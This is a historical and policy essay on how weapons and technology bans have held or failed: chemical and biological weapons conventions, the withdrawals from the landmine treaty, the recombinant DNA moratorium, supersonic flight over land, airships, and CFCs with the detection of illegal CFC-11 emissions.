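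The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war but let its members go on making and storing it. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others attached reservations under which they would observe the rule only towards other members, and only until an enemy broke it. In practice they had promised not to use gas first, and they kept the means to retaliate. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

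The major powers all had gas in the Second World War, yet none used it on a large scale on the battlefields of Europe. Nazi Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas in enormous numbers, and these victims had no means of retaliating. It held back against armies, even though it alone had nerve agents, which are much more lethal than the gases of the First World War. According to later accounts, Otto Ambros, a chemist who managed their production, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too, and in greater quantity. The Allies had no nerve agents, but Hitler's mistaken belief would have deterred him as much as a correct one.

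Churchill wanted to consider using poison gas in July 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London. He asked his chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using it would benefit Britain, and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised that gas would not be decisive and would invite retaliation. Churchill was not persuaded, but he gave way, complaining that he could not oppose "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

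### Taboo, deterrence or a poor weapon

The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that moral objections deserve more credit than they usually get for restraint in the use of gas. He thinks neither fear of retaliation nor the military defects of gas can explain why states singled it out. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each feared the other's bombers, and armies worked to improve many other weapons that were clumsy at first. Price thinks gas was different partly because the Hague ban came before the weapon. Anyone who wanted to use gas therefore had to justify it from the beginning, which had not been true of the machine gun or high explosive. Later treaties and public campaigns strengthened the stigma until not using gas seemed normal.

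On this view, gas had limited military value because wind can blow it back over the troops who released it, trained soldiers can put on masks in seconds, and contaminated ground slows an advancing army. Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that the habits of armed forces also discouraged its use. Armies of the 1930s had built their plans around other weapons and neglected gas, so by 1939 they were poorly prepared to use it and advised their governments against it. Price could reply that the stigma was one reason for the neglect. We can't easily separate the stigma from doubts about military value, because an officer who found gas distasteful had a reason to call it ineffective.

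However, gas is effective against people without protection, and states later used it mainly against such people. Italy, a party to the Geneva Protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia from late 1935, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Iraq, a party since 1931, began using gas against Iran in 1983. United Nations teams confirmed this from 1984 onwards, but outside powers did little, and Iraq's attacks grew. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people.

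Iraq's conduct in early 1991 is much easier to explain by deterrence and military value than by a taboo on chemical weapons. Iraq still had such weapons when a coalition led by the United States attacked its forces that January, but it did not use them. In March, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that later investigated the country's weapons, Iraqi helicopters dropped bombs filled with sarin, a nerve agent, on rebels around Karbala. The government was no more scrupulous in January than in March, but the coalition had masks and nuclear weapons, which the rebels lacked, and Washington had threatened severe consequences. The comparison isn't perfect, since by March the regime was fighting to survive.

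The best evidence for Price's view comes from the Pacific. By the spring of 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan could barely have retaliated against American forces. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, suggested using gas on Japanese troops dug into islands, where it would probably have worked. The United States was not a party to the Protocol, but it still did not use gas. Shame, or something like it, seems to have held the government back, although it did use atomic bombs on Japan that August.

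Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) shows how deterrence and stigma can work together. Two enemies who agreed to use "some gas" would have to settle how much, where and against whom, and would soon disagree, whereas "no gas" needs no explanation. City bombing had no such clear limit, since bombs aimed at a dockyard also hit the houses around it. Stigma helped to set gas apart from other weapons, and fear of retaliation gave governments a reason not to use it. Price is therefore right about why gas became a separate category, but he understates how much deterrence did to keep it out of the war in Europe. Churchill and Marshall both considered using gas, so it was not quite a taboo in the strict sense of something unthinkable.

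### Gas after the ban on making it

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed two of the gaps in the Protocol. It prohibited making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons under its supervision, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. This was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of a whole category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

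Syria shows the limit of inspecting only what a government declares. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds, and perhaps more than a thousand. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By April 2014 its forces were dropping chlorine on towns held by rebels. Chlorine has many lawful uses, so nobody had required Syria to hand it over. But a sarin attack in 2017 suggests that the government had also kept or remade some of what it had promised to destroy. After the government fell in December 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said that more than a hundred sites might have been involved in the programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

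The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russian troops had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine. OPCW laboratories later found riot-control gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches, though the organisation did not name the user. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use that gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said Russia's use of such chemicals was widespread. Russia denies this and makes similar accusations against Ukraine. Ukraine could easily make tear gas to retaliate, but it depends on weapons from allies who would object. A state may therefore be unable to retaliate for political reasons even when it has the means.

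### Biological weapons and the promise nobody could check

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had spent more than 25 years developing, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the country could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it would lose little by abstaining alone. It also had something to gain, because biological weapons are cheaper than nuclear ones, and a superpower that kept perfecting them would show poorer countries how to threaten it. Public anger over the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam gave Nixon another reason to make a gesture.

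The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The Soviet Union had helped write the convention and was one of the three states that kept its official texts. At about the same time, it was setting up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that concealed much of an expanding weapons programme. This was the largest biological weapons programme in history, and most of its growth came after the Soviet Union had signed the convention. It involved dozens of institutes and factories, and the highest estimates put its peak staff at about 60,000.

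The first public clue came from an accident in the spring of 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government suspected a nearby military laboratory and asked for an explanation in 1980. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon to renounce biological weapons, found the meat explanation plausible when Soviet doctors presented it to him. In 1992 he was able to lead a team to the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with his colleagues, reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that animals had died farther along the same line.

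Insiders revealed the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. Those governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, and the two sides agreed to visit some of each other's sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, was among the Soviet visitors to the United States in December 1991. He had believed that the Americans were cheating too, but the abandoned buildings he saw persuaded him otherwise. The following year he emigrated to the United States, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Further visits broke down in the 1990s, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

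Alibek's change of mind suggests that inspections might have helped in the 1970s. Many Soviet officials assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick, so they put p close to zero, and the convention gave the Americans no way to prove them wrong. The Soviets also kept their programme secret without punishment for fourteen years, until Pasechnik defected. Inspectors with a 10% chance of finding it each year would have been more likely than not to find it within seven years. But Soviet leaders may have wanted the advantage whatever the Americans did, in which case they would have refused to let inspectors in.

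Biological weapons are also hard to inspect for. The equipment that makes them can also make vaccines, a small stock can be dangerous, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. A ban on AI would face a similar problem because computers also have ordinary uses. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. The convention still has no inspectors.

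### Landmines and the right to leave

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, on anti-personnel mines is stricter than the Geneva Protocol. Members may "never under any circumstances" use, make, keep or transfer the mines (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they may not attach reservations. A member therefore can't use mines even if an invader is laying them on its land. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, secured these terms by negotiating outside the usual United Nations talks, where any state could block agreement. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but 122 countries signed in December 1997, and members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines.

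A threat to retaliate does little to support a ban on mines, because a defender wants them to slow down infantry whether or not that infantry has mines of its own. Gas, by contrast, is useful mainly against an enemy who lacks it. Countries that feared no invasion therefore gave up little by keeping the mine treaty. Countries on Russia's border faced a harder choice. Finland joined only in 2012. In 2015 it was "proud to declare", on the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, that it had destroyed well over a million mines.

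Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed what these countries expected. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. Liang (2025) reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that they did so because threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had greatly increased. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. A member can leave six months after giving notice, and all five countries did.

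| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left | Years as a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | about 22 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | about 21 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | about 20 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | about 14 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | about 13 |

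China Daily (2025) gives the years in which the Baltic states joined. Sources differ slightly on the exit dates. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, places all five exits in 2026, although MAG itself had marked the three Baltic departures on 27 December.

The governments gave nearly identical reasons for leaving. *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, cites defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment". Poland's defence minister said that the country could not let itself be put in a straitjacket. But in 2024 Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving, according to Ivanova (2026) in *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall*, a commentary from a Belarusian think tank. Their commander said that more modern weapons were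 far more efficient, and that watching over minefields in peacetime would take too many people. Estonian officers also thought their country could defend itself inside the treaty.

Finland, at least, had military reasons for its exit, though the soldiers' doubts might suggest that the exits were mainly a signal to Russia and to voters. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), lists political changes in the United States and Finland, and Finland's population and economy, among the causes. It gives most weight to new assessments of how Russia fights, drawn from the war in Ukraine. If the study is right, Finland had learned that a weapon it had thought dispensable was useful.

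Ukraine's position gave its neighbours another reason to leave the treaty quickly. Under the treaty, a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is in an armed conflict, so Ukraine, a member since 2005, still had to forgo mines that Russia was using extensively. Its government complained that this gave the aggressor an asymmetric advantage, and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The withdrawal rule is meant to stop governments from leaving when they most want the weapon, but it also encourages a government that fears war to leave while it is still at peace.

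### What has been made and laid since

By early December 2026, none of the five was known to have laid any anti-personnel mines. Poland intends to keep them in storage. Its deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, told AP that the army would lay them only when there was a realistic threat of Russian aggression, because Poles use the border land every day (*Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, 2026). The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours. When Ivanova wrote in February, Latvia had not mined its border or announced plans to buy or make mines.

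Production has moved more slowly than the speeches. Poland would be making anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War and might export some to Ukraine, according to Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish (2026), in *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*. In the summer of 2026 its procurement agency was consulting manufacturers about well over ten million mines. The head of one manufacturer, Belma, hoped to win the work when interviewed for Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*, but the agency had not yet chosen a supplier. Finland wants a million mines for €100 million, about as many as it destroyed by 2015. It expects to sign contracts by late 2027 and start production in 2028, according to Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*.

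Lithuania had planned to start production in 2026, but it is less clear how far it has got. LRT's *Lithuanian military receives Estonian anti-tank mines worth over €3m* (2026) reports a delivery in June, but the treaty has never banned anti-tank mines. In late November Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) still described the Polish and Finnish mines as planned. All five countries have formally ended their renunciation, but in practice it seems likely to last another year or more in Finland and may never end in Latvia. Destroying the stockpiles delayed the reversal somewhat, as dismantling reactors did in Germany. The delay is short because mines are simple devices and Belma already makes anti-tank mines.

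### What a count of treaties leaves out

Whether a treaty is still in force is a poor measure of how durable a weapons ban is. The Geneva Protocol (now a century old), the two conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Ottawa Convention are all still in force, so all four would count as successes. The number of member states is only a slightly better measure.

| Member | Ban | Bound from | First broke or left it | How | Still a member? |
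|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Gas | 1928 | 1935 | Used it on a victim who could not reply | Yes |
| Iraq | Gas | 1931 | 1983 | The same | Yes |
| Soviet Union | Biological weapons | 1975 | At once | Secret programme | Yes, as Russia |
| Syria | Chemical weapons | 2013 | 2014 | Use against rebels, and hidden stocks | Yes |
| Ukraine | Mines | 2006 | 2022 | Use under invasion | Yes |
| Finland | Mines | 2012 | 2026 | Gave notice and left | No |

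A treaty's membership count falls only when states openly withdraw. It does not change when a member violates the treaty secretly or uses a banned weapon on people who cannot retaliate. Even open withdrawals seem to change it little. The Ottawa Convention had 166 members before the withdrawals, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign against mines. After the withdrawals and Lebanon's accession, it has 162. Ukraine is still a member, although a report on mine clearance that ReliefWeb carried in 2025 lists its use of mines among grave breaches of the treaty.

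A long record of membership is also a poor guide to the risk in a crisis. Until 2025 no state had left the Ottawa Convention. By a rough count, its members had nearly 4,000 years of membership between them, which would suggest an annual risk of withdrawal below 0.1% for each. Then five of the six members that belong to NATO and border Russia gave notice within two months, while Norway, the sixth, stayed. The other members were never very likely to leave, so their record was almost no help in predicting what a state on Russia's border would do when it felt threatened.

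Open withdrawal is the easiest of these failures to respond to. The five governments gave their reasons and six months' notice, and the remaining members had time to object, though in their joint report they only expressed "regret". An enemy can also prepare for a weapon it knows is coming. Other countries had no such warning of the Soviet programme, and the Ethiopians could have done little even with a warning.

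A count of members can also leave out countries that show restraint without joining. The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, but Abramson notes that for decades it produced no new anti-personnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It supplied none to other countries until late 2024, when it began sending them to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that allows American commanders to use mines anywhere in the world. Although this did not change the number of members, it may prove a bigger loss to the ban than any of the five withdrawals.

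## Safer versions and substitutes

The war in Ukraine changed how Finland saw the ban on mines. Inventions can also change how a country sees a ban, and can either weaken or strengthen it. If somebody invents a version of the banned technology that seems safe, people who want the technology back can argue for it without denying that the old version was dangerous. Italy's government argued this way when it presented small reactors as a break with the plants that voters had rejected. A substitute, meaning another technology that does the same job well enough, helps to preserve a ban. People who have a substitute can give up the banned technology without losing much, so they have little to gain by cheating.

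Substitutes also make it harder to tell a renunciation from the decline of a technology that was losing its customers anyway.

### A pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had combined DNA from a bacterium with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the genes into *E. coli*, but he stopped because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

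Other biologists went on, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had given *E. coli* genes that made it resistant to an antibiotic. Worried colleagues then approached the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to pause. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the pause covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, which were those with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause.

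In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and voted to replace the pause with rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. These set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice at the lowest level to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out at the highest. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

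| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause on some experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months |
| Provisional rules agreed at Asilomar | February 1975 to July 1976 | about 17 months |
| First NIH guidelines | July 1976 to the end of 1978 | about 2½ years |
| Relaxation | 1979 to about 1982 | about 3 years |

By the end, universities and other local institutions handled what little oversight remained. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the whole process set research back by two or three years at most. He gives this estimate in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director. The pause was a true moratorium, because the scientists who called for it wanted the technology and had said what would end the pause. No substitute was displacing gene splicing, which was the most exciting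 method in biology, so even seven months of universal restraint is fairly impressive.

### Why biologists relaxed the rules

The scientists at Asilomar had few data on which to base a defensible judgement, as Berg (2004) admits in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*. Their rules made the shortage worse for a time because, as Fredrickson points out, the rules restricted the experiments that could have measured the risk.

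Evidence about the risks improved slowly. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign genes to K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, would not turn it into an epidemic germ. Biologists at the NIH then tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the live bacteria had infected none of the mice. Critics replied that some of the purified DNA could still infect mice, though far less readily than the virus itself, and that results for K-12 might not hold for other strains. Biologists also found that species exchange genes in nature, so moving genes between species in the laboratory was less novel than it had seemed.

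This showed that some specific fears were exaggerated, though it did not prove that every experiment was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories were doing more and more of the work without accidents. Much stronger evidence came after the rules had gone. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented harm to public health.

Walters thinks the guidelines were slow to change mainly because they had no clear process for revision, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. The National Library of Medicine notes that the guidelines allowed for amendment, though that does not mean they had a clear procedure for it. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, was complaining that the NIH's committee had become "ponderous". Two years later some of the other organisers wanted to make the rules voluntary.

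### Scientists as judges of their own work

Most of the people who decided that recombinant DNA was safe enough to study wanted to study it themselves. Walters concedes that the invitation list for Asilomar was narrow and the meeting only half public. The agenda left out biological warfare, genetic changes to human beings and the release of modified crops. The NIH, which then wrote the rules, also funded the research. Stanford and Boyer also stood to make money. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had called for, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to commercialize the technique.

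Berg replies that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm themselves, even though doing so somewhat hindered their own work. He adds that the other issues were still far in the future, whereas the risk to health was immediate. His first point explains why people accepted the decision but does not show that the scientists were impartial judges. He also says that the participants did not want to leave the rules "to be set by others", which gave them a motive to regulate themselves, but also to do so lightly. Still, the rules they adopted were, if anything, too strict, and if they had only wanted to avoid restrictions, they could have said nothing in 1974, when hardly anybody outside their field knew there was a problem.

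The NIH could punish researchers effectively by withholding grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation, and the NIH penalised him through his funding for the next three years. Private companies had little to fear from this sanction, but firms such as Genentech submitted their plans voluntarily.

Outsiders did get some say. From late 1978 the NIH's committee included more members who were not scientists. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier work, the city council halted such work in 1976 and asked a board of residents to look into it. The board questioned both sides for months and recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH's rules with some extra safeguards. The city made this law in 1977, which the National Library of Medicine overlooks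 when it states that none of the federal, state or local laws proposed in those years passed. The Cambridge example suggests that people who aren't specialists can assess a specialist's assurances, though the residents depended on the specialists' willingness to disagree in front of them.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge on their way down and reach people on the ground as a loud crack, the sonic boom. In 1964 the American government tested public reaction by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States.

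The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) says that the regulators of 1973 wanted to protect people from sonic booms and had no objection to speed itself. Researchers could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept, so the regulators used a speed limit as a crude but reliable way to prevent all booms. They also thought that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and they allowed special permits partly so that somebody could demonstrate this.

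Engineers have since taken two approaches to the sonic boom. One is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves do not merge into a sharp crack. NASA's experimental X-59, which flew tests in March 2026, is meant to produce what AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) describes as a quieter "thump". The other, Mach cutoff, depends on the weather. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground, so a shock wave bends upward as it descends. If an aircraft flies high enough and only a little faster than sound, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this on 10 February 2025 with a small test aircraft. Mach cutoff works up to about Mach 1.3, whereas Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, cruised at Mach 2.

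On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations, he gave the agency 180 days, but it did not propose a new rule until 30 June 2026, almost seven months late. The proposal would let airlines fly at any speed as long as the boom's pressure on the ground was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, roughly an eighteenth of Concorde's. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026) gives 17 August as the last day for public comments. Congress was considering its own bill that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). No final rule had been reported by early December 2026, so the ban still seemed to be in force after 53 years.

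Supersonic passenger flights across America would not begin immediately after repeal. The FAA still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and it does not expect a manufacturer to apply for approval of an airliner before then. The proposal also excludes any low-boom design whose thump exceeds the limit, because the agency thinks that approach needs more research. An international standard for such designs is not due until 2031.

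The case for lifting the ban on supersonic flight is good in principle. If the boom never reaches the ground, the original reason for the speed limit is gone, and a limit on the boom itself protects people just as well. But the evidence is weaker than the proposal's confident tone suggests. Test pilots have flown at Mach cutoff, where the boom doesn't reach the ground, on particular days in suitable conditions. The FAA reports only that manufacturers say avionics may make this possible in regular service. The president ordered the repeal before the agency chose its limit, and the agency's eight meetings in August 2025 were with manufacturers and trade associations. The public could comment later, but by then the decision to end the ban had been made and the remaining question was how to do it.

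The United States may have given up little when it banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Congress had already stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, partly because of its cost. Concorde did badly even over the oceans, where sonic booms were legal. Only fourteen entered airline service, they burned a great deal of fuel, and the last one retired in 2003. A large market over land might have paid for a better successor, so the ban may have contributed to the poor economics. But ordinary jets were a cheap and adequate substitute, and they probably did more than the ban to prevent the spread of supersonic airliners. Air forces, whose needs subsonic jets could not meet, kept building supersonic aircraft.

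### Airships after the Hindenburg

On 6 May 1937 the German airship Hindenburg, which was filled with flammable hydrogen, caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, and 36 people died. No airship has provided regular passenger service across an ocean since. AI Impacts lists airships among its plausible cases of people resisting a tempting technology, though it has not investigated them.

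A safer airship was already possible in principle, because it could be filled with helium, which does not burn. The Hindenburg's designers had originally wanted to use helium, but nearly all the world's supply came from the United States, which restricted exports. After the fire Congress relaxed the restrictions, but in 1938 Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, refused to release the gas because he feared that Nazi Germany would put it to military use. The Germans finished a sister ship, filled it with hydrogen and flew it without paying passengers. In 1940 they scrapped it for its metal.

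Aeroplanes were meanwhile taking the market. Pan American's flying boats had carried passengers across the Pacific since October 1936, and its rival Atlantic service opened in June 1939. A flying boat cruised at more than twice the speed of an airship and needed a much smaller ground crew. But the Hindenburg had no competition on the North Atlantic when it burned, and it had sold most of its places the previous summer. The fire therefore probably ended airship travel a few years sooner than aeroplanes would have. With helium, airships might have lasted until the war, but they would be very unlikely to have survived the long-range airliners that came out of it.

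This makes the Hindenburg a poor example of renunciation, and the usual account, that one horrifying film ended an industry, is too simple. Britain is a better example because it abandoned its airship programme after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and broke up a sister ship that had flown to Canada and back, though the cost of airships during an economic slump also contributed to the decision. The US Navy, which had helium, kept small airships until the early 1960s because they could patrol for longer than aeroplanes.

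### CFCs and their replacements

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are a much better example of a real renunciation. They were cheap, did not burn, and worked well in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Their makers had no commercial reason to stop. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

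Governments at first promised only to halve production of CFCs. They agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990, after the chemical company DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs and manufacturers had begun to develop replacements. Production for most uses ended in rich countries in 1996 and in the rest of the world in 2010. Substitutes made the stricter treaty possible, but the first, weaker treaty had given companies a reason to invest in substitutes. People had to give up only a group of chemicals, which is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up refrigeration.

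The first substitutes, HCFCs, also damage ozone, though less. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* explains that rich countries had phased them out by 2020, apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment, and that developing countries are due to finish by 2030. Many users switched to HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. Each change briefly made the previous chemical more attractive to anyone willing to break the rules.

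Suppose a foam maker saves $100,000 a year by using an illegal gas and has a 10% chance each year of being caught. A fine of less than $1 million will not deter it. If a good substitute reduces the saving to $10,000, a fine of $100,000 is enough. But if the government then restricts the substitute and its price rises, the $100,000 fine may no longer be enough. Something like this probably happened in China, which began limiting substitutes called HCFCs in 2013.

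### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was one of the main gases used to make insulating foam. It has no natural source and stays in the air for about fifty years, long enough to mix around the world. Two networks of remote stations measure it continually. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the decline in its concentration slowed from 0.8% a year between 2002 and 2012 to 0.5% a year between 2014 and 2018. The decline should have sped up, because old foam and equipment were leaking less each year.

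The slower decline could have had a cause other than new emissions, such as a change in air circulation, and in 2016 the researchers still presented it as an open question. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres was also growing, which pointed to a new source in the north. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the American agency NOAA, and his colleagues reported that emissions had risen to an average of about 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, about 13,000 more than the average from 2002 to 2012.

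Scientists traced the source by combining spikes in CFC-11 at stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, with models of the wind. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for roughly 60% of the global increase, give or take 40 percentage points. Few other regions have stations placed to detect such a source, so nobody knows where the rest came from. In *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, names Hebei and Shandong as the main provinces. The agency had already investigated on the ground and found widespread illegal use by foam makers.

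The evidence suggests that the extra CFC-11 came from new production rather than from old foam leaking faster than expected. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 were also higher than expected in eastern China, and they fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, as we would expect if factories had started making the gas and then stopped.

China's environment ministry disputed the findings. But it agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, as HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports, and the government cracked down on producers. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, about a quarter, between 2018 and 2019 and returned to their level before 2013. "We raised a red flag," Montzka says in Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise of a Climate Super-Pollutant*. He can reasonably take some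 credit, although the earlier fall in the associated chemicals suggests that some production was ending before the crackdown took full effect.

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions totaled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. They expect these emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery by five to sixteen months worldwide and by up to three years over Antarctica. Some of the illegal gas is still inside foam and will leak out over decades.

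The violation lasted about six years and was publicly announced five years after the first rise. That was much faster than in the case of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed hidden for fourteen years, and the scientists didn't need a defector or permission to enter a factory. But few banned technologies leave a trace that can be measured from another country.

The treaty's exemptions may do more harm than the cheating did. Companies are still allowed to make ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products, and Reimann and colleagues (2026) note that the treaty doesn't limit the amounts, although countries must report them. Experts had assumed that about 0.5% of these chemicals escaped. A summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration puts the new projection at 3.6%, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by six to eleven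 years if nothing changes.

### What a claim of safety must show

A claim that a technology is safe has to address the harm that led to the ban and hold for the way people will use the technology. Helium would have prevented another fire like the Hindenburg's, but it would not have saved R101's passengers from the storm that helped bring the airship down. Replacing CFCs with HFCs removed the danger to ozone but left a danger to the climate that few had considered in 1987. No test can rule out every unknown harm, so a cautious government would relax a ban in steps and keep measuring the risks, as the NIH did after 1978.

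The number of successful trials matters too. If a method has worked n times without failing, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n, provided that the trials resemble ordinary use. After thirty quiet supersonic flights, the failure rate could still be almost one in ten, so an airline making a hundred such flights a day could produce nearly ten booms daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a failure, in all kinds of weather.

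Trials of this sort are acceptable only if a failure does limited damage. A sonic boom is a nuisance that lasts a second, and biologists could test polyoma, a virus that harms mice, in a sealed laboratory. When one failure could be a catastrophe, nobody can show that failures are rare by waiting to count them. The case for safety then has to rest on understanding why the technology cannot fail in that way, or on testing its parts, and both are easier to get wrong than a trial.

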